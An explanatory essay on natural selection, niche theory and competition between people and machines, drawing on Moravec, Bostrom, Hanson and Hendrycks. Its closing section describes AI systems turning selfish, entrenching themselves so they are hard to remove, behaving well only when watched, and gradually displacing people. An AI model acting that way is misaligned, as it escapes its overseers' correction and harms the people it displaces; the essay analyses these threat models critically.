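# Would a machine-dominated world have room for people, and which people would be fittest for it?

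## What do "room" and "fittest" mean here?

Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in November 1859. Less than four years later, the English writer Samuel Butler applied the theory of natural selection to engines and clocks in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He concluded that people were building their own successors as the dominant inhabitants of the Earth. Some writers on artificial intelligence now make a similar argument in earnest. They hold that once machines do most of the thinking and working, the world will come to suit machines, and unaugmented humans, meaning people whose brains and genes technology has not altered, will lose out. Others also ask which sorts of people would survive or multiply if conditions changed that much.

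Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. He thought watches might one day drive clocks to extinction, and he called the bump under a tobacco pipe's bowl a vestigial organ, left over from a broad foot that kept the hot pipe off the table. The letter is playful, but its main prediction is serious. Butler expected machines to become to people what people are to horses and dogs, and to treat people kindly because they would need human hands to build, feed, mend and scrap them. He recognized that this need would last only until machines had "reproductive organs" of their own, so his guess about kindness depends on how long machines go on needing people. He argued that people would probably be better off domesticated, but he ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

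### Selection and fitness

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when variants with heritable differences multiply at different rates. Butler saw that something similar could happen to machines, with usefulness to people determining which ones multiplied. In 1863, people built another steam engine if somebody wanted one. People were the engines' environment, and they didn't copy a design that nobody wanted, however well made it was.

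The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions, in what the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
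3. Heritability: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

The list doesn't specify how inheritance must work, and Lewontin counted culture as well as genes. It also doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster, because its share of the total grows even as both increase. Firms and software could therefore meet the conditions too, though whether AI systems do depends on how people build and replace them.

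People who discuss "the fittest people" often overlook heritability. Suppose some temperament makes people rich in an economy full of machines. If these rich people have no more surviving children than anyone else, or if their children do not inherit the temperament, it will be no more common a century later, and the people who had it will have done well without being fitter in the biological sense.

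Fitness is how fast a type multiplies in a given environment, so the word has no definite meaning until the environment is specified. Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, copied itself in a test tube. In the plain mixture, the ordinary RNA and a mutant both doubled every minute, so they were equally fit. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. At those rates, starting from equal numbers and with ample ingredients, an hour would produce about 42,000 mutants for each ordinary molecule. The molecules were the same in both mixtures, so their relative fitness depended on the environment.

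The phrase "survival of the fittest" is slightly newer than Butler's letter. The philosopher Herbert Spencer introduced it in October 1864, in an instalment of his *Principles of Biology*, as another term for natural selection, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest*. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, liked the phrase so much that he crossed out "natural selection" in his own copy of the *Origin* and pencilled in the new phrase. He complained to Darwin that readers took "selection" to imply an intelligent chooser. Darwin put both phrases in a chapter title from the fifth edition on, but thought it was too late to replace "natural selection" throughout.

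After Wallace's change of wording, readers stopped looking for a chooser but began to hear "fittest" as praise. When the theologian James Martineau paraphrased the law as survival of the "better", Spencer replied in *Mr. Martineau On Evolution* (1872) that it concerned whoever was "constitutionally fittest to thrive under the conditions in which they are placed", and that what people call inferiority very often causes survival. He argued that size, strength and sagacity reduce fertility, so a species that doesn't need them for its way of life gains by losing them. His example was parasites, which he said had more species than all other animals put together. Someone could therefore accept a forecast of which people will multiply in a world of machines and still think the result dreadful.

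A different complaint is that the phrase is empty. If the fittest are by definition whoever leaves the most offspring, then "the fittest survive" means only that those who leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. Biologists have invited this complaint by defining fitness that way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* recounts. Philosophers usually reply that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, one type is fitter than another in a stated environment if it will probably leave more offspring there, even if it is unlucky and leaves none. Because the link between fitness and reproduction is then probabilistic, a claim about who is fitter can turn out to be false.

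This reply runs into trouble when the number of offspring varies from year to year. A type that has two offspring every year and a type that alternates between one and three have the same average, but the steady type grows faster, because over two years it multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the other by only 1 × 3 = 3. Correcting the definition for variance leads to further corrections, probably without end. One promising repair, by Pence and Ramsey, is to measure fitness by long-run growth over all the lines of descent an individual might have.

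Calling survivors the fittest after the event still explains nothing. The claim "The fittest people will survive the arrival of AI" is empty until the writer names a trait, an environment, and a reason why people with that trait would multiply faster there. With those details, the claim can be wrong, so it becomes worth arguing about.

### Room as a niche

A type can multiply slowly and still be in no danger, so fitness alone does not determine whether there is room for it. Ecologists call this room a niche, meaning a set of conditions and resources on which a type can maintain its numbers. G. Evelyn Hutchinson defined it geometrically in *Concluding Remarks* (1957). Each variable that matters to a species, such as temperature, has its own axis, with a lowest and a highest value at which the species can survive and reproduce. Two variables define an area, three a volume, and *n* a region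 in *n* dimensions. Every point in that region is a state of the environment in which the species could last indefinitely. Hutchinson called the region the fundamental niche, and the part of it where the species survives in the presence of a competitor the realised niche.

On this account, room can disappear in two ways. The required conditions may stop existing anywhere, even though the niche, defined as a set of conditions, hasn't changed. This would happen to people if machines made the air unbreathable. Or the conditions may still exist but a competitor has taken them over, as would happen if the fields and the air were fine but machines outbid people for all the farmland. A forecast of one kind of loss is not evidence for the other.

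The best-known rule about competitors is the principle of competitive exclusion, which the biologist Garrett Hardin summarized in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960) as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". If two populations that do not interbreed do exactly the same thing in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the slower one will eventually go extinct. Hutchinson credits the mathematics to Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka and the experiments to G. F. Gause.

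Hardin explained the rule with an imaginary savings bank that has two depositors and pays one 2 percent interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined balance reaches two million dollars, the bank takes one million, drawing from each in proportion to their balance. Eventually the depositor earning 2.01 percent has all the money. Any gap in rates leads to this outcome, and a larger gap brings it sooner. If the two start with equal balances, the depositor earning 2 percent is down to a last penny after roughly 190,000 years. If the better rate were 20 percent, it would take about 113 years.

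The seizures ruin the slower depositor. Without them, both balances would grow forever, like the bacteria in surplus broth, though the slower depositor's share of the total would keep shrinking.

The rule is hard to apply to real species. Hardin conceded that no experiment can refute it by itself, because when two similar species go on living together, ecologists conclude that they must differ in some unnoticed way. For more than a decade, Thomas Park and his collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always wiped out the other, but under some fixed conditions the winner varied. In the wild, a weaker competitor may also survive in a refuge. Hutchinson describes two freshwater shrimps of the British Isles, *Gammarus pulex* and *Gammarus deubeni*. The first has two or three times the reproductive potential of the second and seems to win where both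 could live, but *deubeni* tolerates more salt and has a refuge in brackish water. This does not fully explain where *deubeni* lives, because it is missing from some suitable, unoccupied sites.

People and machines are only partial competitors. People need food, which data centres do not, but both need land and energy, among other things. Machines could therefore exclude people but are not certain to, depending on how much overlap people can tolerate.

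### A worked example

Ecology textbooks handle partial overlap with a pair of equations named after Lotka and Volterra. Let H be the number of people and M the number of machines:

dH/dt = rH(K − H − aM) / K

dM/dt = sM(L − M − bH) / L

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the numbers of people and machines change. *K* is how many people the environment would support with no machines in it, and *L* is how many machines it would support with no people. The growth rates *r* and *s* apply when each type is rare and the other is absent. The coefficients *a* and *b* measure overlap. Each machine uses up as much of the people's capacity as *a* people would, and each person uses up as much of the machines' capacity as *b* machines would.

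Both types persist if each can increase from small numbers while the other is at full strength. Set M equal to L and H close to zero in the first equation, and people increase only if K is greater than aL. The same step for machines requires L to be greater than bK. The condition for stable coexistence is therefore

a < K/L and b < L/K.

If one inequality holds and the other is reversed, the type that can still increase when rare excludes its rival. If both are reversed, the winner depends on the starting numbers. The growth rates do not appear in the coexistence condition. When that condition holds, machines that double overnight bring the two populations to equilibrium sooner, but the equilibrium is the same. Hardin's bank behaves differently because its two depositors share a single ceiling and differ only in their rates.

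As an illustration, not a real-world estimate, let K be 100 people, L be 1,000 machines, and b be 1, so that each person takes up one unit of the machines' capacity. The machines' side of the condition holds because b is below 1,000/100, or 10. People persist only if a is below 100/1,000, or 0.1.

If each machine uses up room for 0.5 people, a thousand machines use up room for 500 people in an environment that had room for 100, and people die out. If each machine uses up room for 0.05 people, the two populations settle where H + 0.05M = 100 and M + H = 1,000, at about 53 people and 947 machines. The table adds cases in which the machines' capacity grows, with K at 100 and b at 1 throughout.

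| Machine capacity (L) | Cost to people of each machine (a) | People | Machines | People's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 53 | 947 | 5.3% |
| 1,500 | 0.05 | 26 | 1,474 | 1.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0 | 2,000 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |

Being "outcompeted" can mean going extinct or having a shrinking share, and *The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), distinguishes the two. The losers in his scenarios are "eudaemonic agents", beings that keep consciousness and pursue some things for their own sake, such as play, love and art. The winners are more efficient agents that have given such things up. In the strong sense, elimination, the winners gradually acquire the losers' resources and the losers go extinct. This happens to people in the example when each machine takes 0.5 from them. In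 the weak sense, marginalisation, the losers live on, "perhaps in undiminished numbers", while their share of the population and of wealth keeps shrinking. The table shows this when machine capacity rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and the amount each machine takes from people falls from 0.05 to 0.005. There are still about 50 people, but their share of the population falls from one in 19 to one in 200.

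Marginalisation can turn into elimination. If each machine's draw on what people need stays at 0.05 while capacity grows, the number of people falls to 26 at a capacity of 1,500 and to zero at 2,000. A forecast that people would survive as a small minority therefore depends on the strong assumption that the machines' total draw stays below the limit however many machines there are. Bostrom doubted whether eudaemonic agents could keep more efficient competitors from taking their property in the long run. Even if they could, he considered marginalisation a disaster because of all the resources they would have put to better use. Someone whose main concern is that people should not die will see a much bigger difference between marginalisation and elimination than he did.

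The equations hold a and b fixed, although people and machines might both change what they need. Either number could also be negative, a possibility that Hutchinson allowed for but did not pursue. If each machine added 0.05 of a person's room, say by growing food, the same calculation would give about 143 people and 857 machines. Butler's machines, which cannot breed without human help, would have a negative b and no capacity of their own. The equations also leave out property and bargaining. Bostrom thought bargains might matter a great deal because intelligent agents, unlike plants, can form alliances, so some of the less efficient kind could end up on the winning side with their safety guaranteed.

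### Who competes with whom

The example pits machines against people and treats all people as alike, but people also compete with each other. That competition can go on whether the human population is shrinking or growing, just as one strain of bacteria can gain on another when both have plenty of food. To come out ahead, people need not be better than machines at anything. They only have to multiply faster than other people in an environment that has machines in it. The people who earn high wages in that environment may not be the ones who have many descendants.

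Organisations also compete, firms with firms and states with states. Lewontin's conditions apply to groups as readily as to individuals, though he warned in 1970 that there was almost no direct evidence of selection at any level other than the individual. He also described cases in which selection at one level opposes selection at another. In the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle inherited outside the nucleus outbreeds the normal kind within a shared cytoplasm, but moulds that carry only the mutant die.

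Competition between organisations could likewise force them to stop protecting their members. Bostrom gives the example of a power that protects its eudaemonic members even though this somewhat lowers its output. Rival powers that care only about output would outperform it, and in the long run it would have to drop the policy or fail. A company that keeps its human staff out of loyalty could lose its customers to one that does not, even if nobody at either company wants to get rid of people.

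Organisations also make the rules for the other contests. Bostrom points out that the way a society is set up partly defines which types are fit, because laws and institutions affect who can multiply. In the worked example, a law that reserved enough farmland for people could reduce each machine's effect on the human population from 0.5 to 0.05. Fifty-three people would then survive instead of none, with no change in the abilities of any person or machine.

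## Why might a world suited to machines leave little room for unaugmented people?

In the worked example, the number of people who survived depended on how much of their room each machine used up, and that figure was only an illustration. Two essays give reasons to expect it to be high. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, argued that human minds would be too expensive to run in a fully developed machine economy. Bostrom, in the essay that separates elimination from marginalisation, added that competition might wear away play, and even consciousness, among minds that began as human. Put together, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

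1. As unclaimed territory runs out, competitors gain less by settling new places and more by making efficient use of the matter they already hold.
2. Every mind has to pay for the storage and computing time it uses.
3. A mind built like a human one needs more of both to do the same work.
4. Play, art and other things that people value for their own sake also cost something, and they stop paying for themselves.
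5. Small differences in cost compound, because a mind that spends less on itself can spend more on growing or on making copies.
6. Nobody restrains the competition.

If all six hold, human-like minds and lives will have a shrinking share of the world's resources, until they have very little or none. Moravec wrote as though this were more or less settled. Bostrom wanted to challenge the comfortable belief that evolution will keep producing things worth having because it has produced minds and culture so far, but he wasn't predicting this outcome. He saw no strong reason to accept or reject the assumption that the default course leads somewhere bad.

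Both men wrote mostly about uploads, which are hypothetical software copies of particular human brains. An upload doesn't need food or farmland, so if even uploads cost too much, a person with a living body should do worse in the same market, though people might be able to stay out of it.

### From territory to storage

Moravec expected robots to settle space because human bodies evolved for one planet and do badly elsewhere. At first, the robots that spread fastest would do best. As they filled the territory they could reach, the frontier would become an ever smaller fraction of it, and success would depend more on getting more out of each piece of matter. He compared this to the miniaturization that had made the computers of 1992 a trillion times more powerful than mechanical calculators. Eventually, all the matter in the inhabited universe would store or compute something useful, forming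 what he called a cyberspace.

He estimated that a human brain would fit into less than 10^15 bits, and that a simulated body with its immediate surroundings would take about a thousand times more, or 10^18 bits per person. A city of a million people would need 10^24 bits. The solar system has about 10^56 atoms, so if every 100 atoms stored one bit, it could hold 10^54 bits, enough for 10^30 such cities. He thought this estimate conservative, because a calculation by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein suggested that the mass and volume of a single hydrogen atom could in principle store about a megabyte.

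An adult's body contains roughly 7 × 10^27 atoms. By the same figures, at 100 atoms per bit, that matter could store about 70 million uploads, each with its own surroundings. In a market that priced matter by what it could compute, a person who stayed alive in that body would give up the rent those uploads would pay for its matter.

Nobody knows whether Moravec's figure of 10^15 bits is right for a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, and simulations that approach the scale of a human brain only by simplifying the biology. It leaves open whether a faithful copy would need only neurons and their connections or would have to include individual molecules. If molecules are needed, Moravec's figure is far too low and uploads would be even less competitive than he thought. There is better support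 for his decision to count bits, because the main hardware bottlenecks for brains of mammalian size, according to the report, are memory and the speed of links between chips, more than raw processing power.

However, the first premise describes a very late stage. While plenty of unclaimed matter is within reach, settlers who move fast can beat slower, thriftier ones even if they waste matter, and no one needs the atoms in anyone's body.

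### A diver among dolphins

Moravec pictured the inhabitants of cyberspace making a living in something like a free market. They would sell their work and buy memory and computing cycles, which they would need as people need food and shelter. Some would turn raw matter into computers, and others would design better computers, broker deals, run banks or make art. Those that earned less than their upkeep would shrink and disappear, or merge with others, as companies do.

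A human upload would be at a disadvantage in this market because it would need extra computing. People in sensory deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours, so Moravec thought that a copied human mind would need a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane. A chess program, by contrast, works directly on a compact description of the position, without simulating a board, pieces or an opponent. Moravec compared the upload to someone in a deep diving suit plodding along among acrobatic dolphins. The upload would also use computing time to translate every dealing with another program into a familiar picture, with data as books and money as gold coins, and then to turn the picture back into an abstraction.

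Moravec left one small niche in which a few humans might earn a living, making human-flavoured art that drew on the same oddities that slowed them at everything else. That niche would last only as long as some customers wanted such art and preferred it to an imitation. He expected many of the other humans to strip away their simulated bodies and then replace parts of their minds, until nothing human remained.

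Moravec's thousandfold difference in storage probably overstates the handicap, because he gave each of the million people in his city a separate set of surroundings, when neighbours could share a street. AI Impacts notes in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that an uploaded mind running twice as fast needs about twice the computing hardware but about the same memory. For a fast mind, memory could therefore be a small part of the hardware it needs, and the handicap would depend mostly on how much computing the simulated body takes, for which Moravec gave no figure. It seems safe to say that a human-style mind would need more resources than a purpose-built one for the same work, but how much more is a guess.

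### Would minds stay whole?

In Bostrom's first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as those that handle arithmetic or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so standards spread. An upload that wants to compete rents an arithmetic module instead of doing its own sums, then a language module, and finally a module that reviews its goals and makes its personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are like people who enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and fall behind their competitors over time.

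Eventually there may be enormous wealth and structures far more intricate than any human brain, with nobody conscious inside them. Bostrom compared these structures to corporations, which most people believe have no feelings beyond those of their staff. He feared a wealthy world with no one left to benefit from it, though he did not object to silicon replacing neurons.

Bostrom acknowledged that this scenario fails if the efficient unit is a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind. A mathematics module might have to be tailored to a particular language module, and both to the module that makes decisions, in which case standard parts would work badly. Economists ask a similar question about why firms do some work in-house when they could buy it from outside, and Bostrom pointed to their research on the costs of contracting. But he saw no compelling reason to be confident that the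 efficient unit is that large. Human minds may be a good design only for brains made of neurons, whose parts nobody can copy at will or connect to another person's brain. Without those limits, a very different design could be best.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expected uploads, which he called ems, to remain recognisably human because he thought brains were too complicated and poorly understood for anyone to usefully rearrange a copied one beyond a limited set of tweaks. His uploads work most of the time for very little pay, but they still fall in love, practise religion and spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds.

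This protection is weaker than efficiency would be, since it ends when somebody works out how to rearrange a mind. Hanson also assumed that when uploads arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability, which would keep human-style minds in demand. But emulation researchers are still working on flies and fish, while AI systems not copied from a brain already do a great deal of skilled work.

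Even if human-sized bundles turn out to be efficient, that would not necessarily leave room for people, because an AI could have a mind of roughly human scope and still cost less to run than a person.

### Work without play

In Bostrom's second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes life good. People enjoy things like humour, games, dancing, friendship and food because they inherited inclinations that were useful to their ancestors. Those inclinations may not stay useful. The fittest way to live might be constant drudgery, which Bostrom described as work to improve the eighth decimal of some measure of output.

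The traits most at risk are those that take time and bring no benefit in competition, but not everything on Bostrom's list seems to fit that description. He included scientific discovery, which competitive minds would presumably still pursue, and friendship and conversation, which may help them cooperate. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, thought that even superintelligent beings would have reason to stay decent, because those who live very long and remember everyone they deal with gain a lot from a reputation for honesty.

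But evolution has often preserved extravagance. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so it is a reliable sign of health, and peahens evolved to prefer it. Human art, parties and expensive clothes may similarly serve as hard-to-fake evidence of wealth, ability or good allies. Future minds might therefore keep art and play to advertise themselves. Bostrom could not rule this out, but he had three doubts.

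Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and software can copy itself without a mate. Future minds may also have easier ways to prove their qualities. A bank already judges a borrower by his statements more than by his watch, and display would be even less useful if an auditor could inspect a mind directly. Some display also isn't worth keeping. Costly display in the future might be less like poetry than like the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, where rival Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth.

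*Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's discussion of a later book by Bostrom, includes an objection to the idea that auditors would make display unnecessary. One participant asked why, if auditing already exists, men don't court women by showing them a certificate from an accounting firm. Others replied that the first man to try it would look strange, and that a bank statement reveals a lack of tact as well as money. Tasteful spending is evidence of both money and culture. Easy proof of wealth has therefore not ended display among people. But people have inherited a taste for display, and a mind designed for work need not have one. The objection therefore gives some hope that play would survive among uploads, but very little that it would survive among AI systems.

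### How a small handicap compounds

A simulated body or a taste for dancing can matter a great deal if it slows growth, even if it uses few resources. Suppose that two groups start at the same size, and that in every period one multiplies by a factor 1 percent smaller than the other's. After *n* periods, the slower group is 0.99^n times the size of the faster one, which is one-half after 69 periods and one-hundredth after about 460. This ratio doesn't depend on how fast the two groups are growing, because the growth they share cancels out.

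If a period is a year, 460 periods would stretch back to the sixteenth century. But Hanson expected an economy of uploads to double every few weeks, so the last column of the table uses a period of three weeks.

| Shortfall in growth factor per period | Periods until relative size halves | Periods until it falls a hundredfold | The hundredfold fall in years, at three weeks per period |
|---|---|---|---|
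| 0.1% | 693 | 4,603 | 265 |
| 1% | 69 | 458 | 26 |
| 10% | 7 | 44 | 2.5 |

When minds reinvest what they don't spend, those with higher costs grow more slowly. Suppose two lineages of minds both earn 10 percent on their wealth each period. One spends 2 percent on upkeep, and the other spends 6 percent because it has simulated bodies. They grow by 8 and 4 percent, so the second lineage's size relative to the first falls a hundredfold in about 122 periods.

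If both are so rich that upkeep takes only 0.02 percent of their wealth without bodies and 0.06 percent with them, the hundredfold fall takes about 12,700 periods, even though bodies still triple the cost of upkeep. Abundance can therefore make the handicap affordable, just as people in rich countries can keep pets and play the piano without being ruined by neighbours who do neither.

### Would abundance last?

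Bostrom argued that present prosperity is an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human inclinations do not fit the conditions people now live in. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs as often as clinics allowed. Hardly anyone does, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children rather than a desire to have as many offspring as possible. Many couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. If conditions stayed the same for long enough, inclinations that lead people to have more descendants would spread.

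Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. It has done so for two centuries, partly because people want only a modest number of children and because pregnancy and growing up are slow. Neither limit would apply to uploads and AI systems. A copy is an adult from its first moment, and Bostrom thought that a population of uploads might double in days or less. If they were free to copy themselves, they would do so until average income fell so low that they could seldom afford another copy. Upkeep would then take most of what each mind earned, so even a small handicap would seriously hurt unaugmented people.

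Settling space would not solve this. Even if settlers travelled outward at the speed of light, the volume within reach would grow only with the cube of the time elapsed. Between the hundredth year and the two-hundredth, that volume would increase eightfold, while a population that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 10^30.

All this explains why minds that copy themselves freely would end up poor, but not why everyone else would. A stranger who makes a million copies of himself doesn't make a landowner with two children any poorer, unless the copies can tax her land, seize it or outbid her for things she has to buy. According to the summary of Bostrom's later book in *Superintelligence 17*, population grows to the limit of resources when each newcomer draws on a common pool, but need not when newcomers have to live on what their parents give them. People who hold secure property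 and multiply slowly could therefore remain prosperous, even alongside many impoverished software minds.

### Would growth stop before people were squeezed out?

Compounding also takes time, and exponential growth quickly runs out of room. If the faster group doubled every period, it would be about 10^138 times larger after 460 periods, but the solar system has only 10^56 atoms.

By Moravec's figures, if the faster group starts as a single mind with its surroundings, at 10^18 bits, it can double about 120 times before it fills the solar system's 10^54 bits. A rival that starts at the same size, but whose growth factor is 1 percent smaller in each period, would then be about 30 percent as large. Storing a megabyte in every atom would allow about 149 doublings and leave the rival at 22 percent. This would marginalise the slower group only mildly, but with a 10 percent shortfall it would be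 about three-millionths of its rival's size after 120 doublings. A trait that slows growth slightly, such as a taste for music, might well survive the race to fill the solar system, while one that slows it more, such as a full simulated body, might not.

Minds that love play could also postpone it, competing as hard as anyone while there was still territory to claim and spending their share on better things afterwards. This would take unusual patience, and Bostrom doubted that a population would keep its original values for so long.

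Once the territory is full, the groups' relative sizes stop changing unless one group gets more out of its matter or takes matter from the other. Whether human-style minds die out or keep a small share therefore depends mostly on whether stronger competitors can seize what those minds have, as the bank did in Hardin's example.

### How free would the competition be?

Moravec made his bluntest forecast about biological people in his 1999 book *Robot*. The computer scientist Bill Joy quoted the passage with alarm in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Moravec wrote that when a land bridge joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north wiped out almost all the pouched mammals of the south within a few thousand years, and that robots in a completely free market would do the same to people. Robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space, which would push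 prices beyond human reach even if nobody wished people any harm.

The fossil record supports this comparison less than he supposed. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, studied *Thylacosmilus*, a southern sabre-toothed predator related to the marsupials, and two species of the northern sabre-toothed cat *Smilodon*. They compared the climates where fossils of each had been found. *Thylacosmilus* shared few climatic conditions with one of the cats and more with the other, but its fossils come from Argentina, where nobody has recorded the second cat. The researchers think it more likely that *Thylacosmilus*, which lived in a narrower range of climates, could not cope with environmental change.

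Their main comparison used only 28 fossil records with uncertain dates, so it is thin evidence alone. But it agrees with *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators* (Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti, 2022), which found that the number of northern carnivore species had no effect on how fast the native predators went extinct. High extinction rates among the native predators go back about 16 million years, while the northern carnivores arrived no more than 9 million years ago. These studies cover only predators. Northern animals did become a large part of South America's fauna, but that doesn't show that they killed off the groups they replaced.

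Modern invasions fit the same pattern. The 2020 review *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to drive native species extinct. Competitors more often reduce native populations without eliminating them. If machines resembled introduced competitors, people would more likely be marginalised than eliminated. Elimination would be more likely if machines attacked people or destroyed what people live on.

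People could still be excluded slowly. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* models species that coexist because the stronger competitors are worse at reaching new sites. An invader that has left its natural enemies behind, and that people keep reintroducing, can escape this kind of trade-off. In the model, it can eventually drive similar native species locally extinct, most readily when the environment is also changing in other ways. The natives' share declines gradually over a long period before they disappear, so an observer partway through could easily think they were only being marginalised. Machines that worked better than people and also multiplied faster would be invaders of this type.

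Unlike animals, people have courts and tax offices. Moravec added in the same passage that people probably have some breathing room, because no existing market is completely free. Governments collect taxes and could use them to support people in style on what robots produce, perhaps for a long time. The sixth premise is therefore false of present economies. Anyone defending the conclusion has to argue that restraints on competition will fail or that nobody will maintain them.

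### Separate places for people and machines

People and machines might also avoid most competition by living apart, like the shrimp that survives in brackish water. Machines are much better suited to space than people are because, as Moravec observed in *The Age of Robots*, a sunlit vacuum is deadly to living tissue but gentle on electronics and mechanical parts. He expected heavy industry to move into the solar system because of high taxes on large or dangerous plants on Earth, and cheap energy and room elsewhere. Earth would become a protected home where people lived on the proceeds. Anyone who wanted to become a powerful machine would have to give up legal standing as a human, accept a severance payment and leave Earth.

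In space, competition would have no such limits. An entity that fell behind its neighbours would probably be "eaten", with others using its materials and useful thoughts for their own purposes. Moravec thought this might be the usual fate of people who left Earth late. In his scheme, unaugmented people are safe because they stay out of this competition.

Hanson predicted a similar arrangement without space travel. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he said that uploads would crowd into a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". People might not be able to live in those cities anyway, because he thought the hardware could run nearly as hot as boiling water.

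A refuge lasts only while the stronger party doesn't want it or can't take it. In his Econlib review of Hanson's book (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that "a while" might be very short. If uploads think like humans and live through years in a single day, even a small risk of conflict in each generation adds up quickly. Hanson's typical upload runs a thousand times faster than a person, so a generation of 25 subjective years passes in about nine days. If each generation had a 1 percent chance of war, the chance of at least one war within a calendar year would be about a third. Caplan thought that AI with a robot-like psychology would leave people in charge, so he saw the danger specifically in human-like minds, whose survival would count as good news under Bostrom's first scenario.

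Moravec did not expect the refuge to last either. Fehlinger's (2001) mailing-list post, *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, quotes a line from *Robot* in which Moravec warned that the genteel life on Earth "cannot last forever", because something from the fast-growing ecology in space would sooner or later return and do harm.

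## Does natural selection favour AI systems over people?

Moravec expected the dangerous competitors to evolve in space. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that they could evolve on Earth, among the AI systems that companies and armies use, without anyone building a hostile machine. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because they differ from one another, new ones resemble old ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Competition leaves people with less and less choice over which kinds spread, and selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks therefore thought the most influential AI systems would probably be selfish and have little regard for people.

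He defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads one's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it is intentional. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. By this definition, a program that takes over a clerk's work and leaves the clerk unemployed may have behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a clerk. An AI system that helps other AI systems but not people also counts as selfish.

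### Variety, copying and competition

Hendrycks expected many AI systems rather than one, because buyers as different as armies and families will want different assistants. By his definition, inheritance requires only that new systems resemble earlier ones to some degree. Developers can produce that resemblance by copying a model and adjusting it, or by training a new one from scratch with the same data and methods. Web browsers have evolved in this way without having offspring. Internet Explorer became slow and failed to display many pages properly, so people stopped using it, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

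Some AI systems will spread faster because they are cheaper or more accurate, but seeming useful or being hard to remove can also help a system spread. Suppose an office can uninstall one assistant in a minute, while another runs its payroll, stock control and door locks. The second will probably still be there in ten years, even if the first does better work.

The argument depends heavily on competition, because people could otherwise refuse to use systems that worried them. Hendrycks imagined a company whose AI has produced good advertisements for a year under close supervision. Supervision costs money and has caught nothing, so the company drops it. Later it lets the system plan whole campaigns, and gives it a bank account and the power to hire staff. Rivals that hold back lose business. The pressure would be stronger in a war. If commanders think they have a 10 percent chance of losing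 control of autonomous weapons but are certain to be defeated without them, they may take the risk.

Hendrycks expected selfish AI systems to outcompete scrupulous ones because scruples rule out options. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, and another might tell it only not to get caught. The second system has every option the first has, plus illegal ones it expects to get away with. Even if most developers are careful, a few careless ones could build the systems that spread.

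Bad behaviour is also hard to eliminate if offenders can tell when they are being watched. Societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without getting rid of it, partly because aggressive people often behave well when they might be caught. Volkswagen similarly built cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

Hendrycks cited the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules followed by Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Later chess programs learned for themselves and played better, but nobody could easily tell why they chose a move. This is good evidence that developers will give up understanding for performance, but much weaker evidence that AI systems will be selfish, because a chess program that nobody understands may still only play chess.

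### People and machines compared

Hendrycks also compared AI systems directly with people. Microprocessors run between a million and a billion times faster than neurons, and even at the lower figure, one second for a person would be like 11 days of thinking time for a machine. People can maintain perhaps 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while an AI system might maintain millions. Human pregnancy lasts nine months, raising a child takes about 20 years, and the child inherits only half of each parent's genes. An AI system could copy itself exactly, as fast as the hardware allowed.

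Most of these are differences in ability rather than fitness. Someone who loses to a machine at Go can still have children. The speed of copying does bear directly on fitness, but in the Lotka–Volterra example, whether people and machines could coexist depended on how much of the people's room each machine used up, not on growth rates. Hendrycks treated automation as a sign that selection already favours AI systems over people. Automation does show AI systems taking over jobs in companies, but it would reduce the number of people only if those who lost their jobs could no longer afford to live or raise children.

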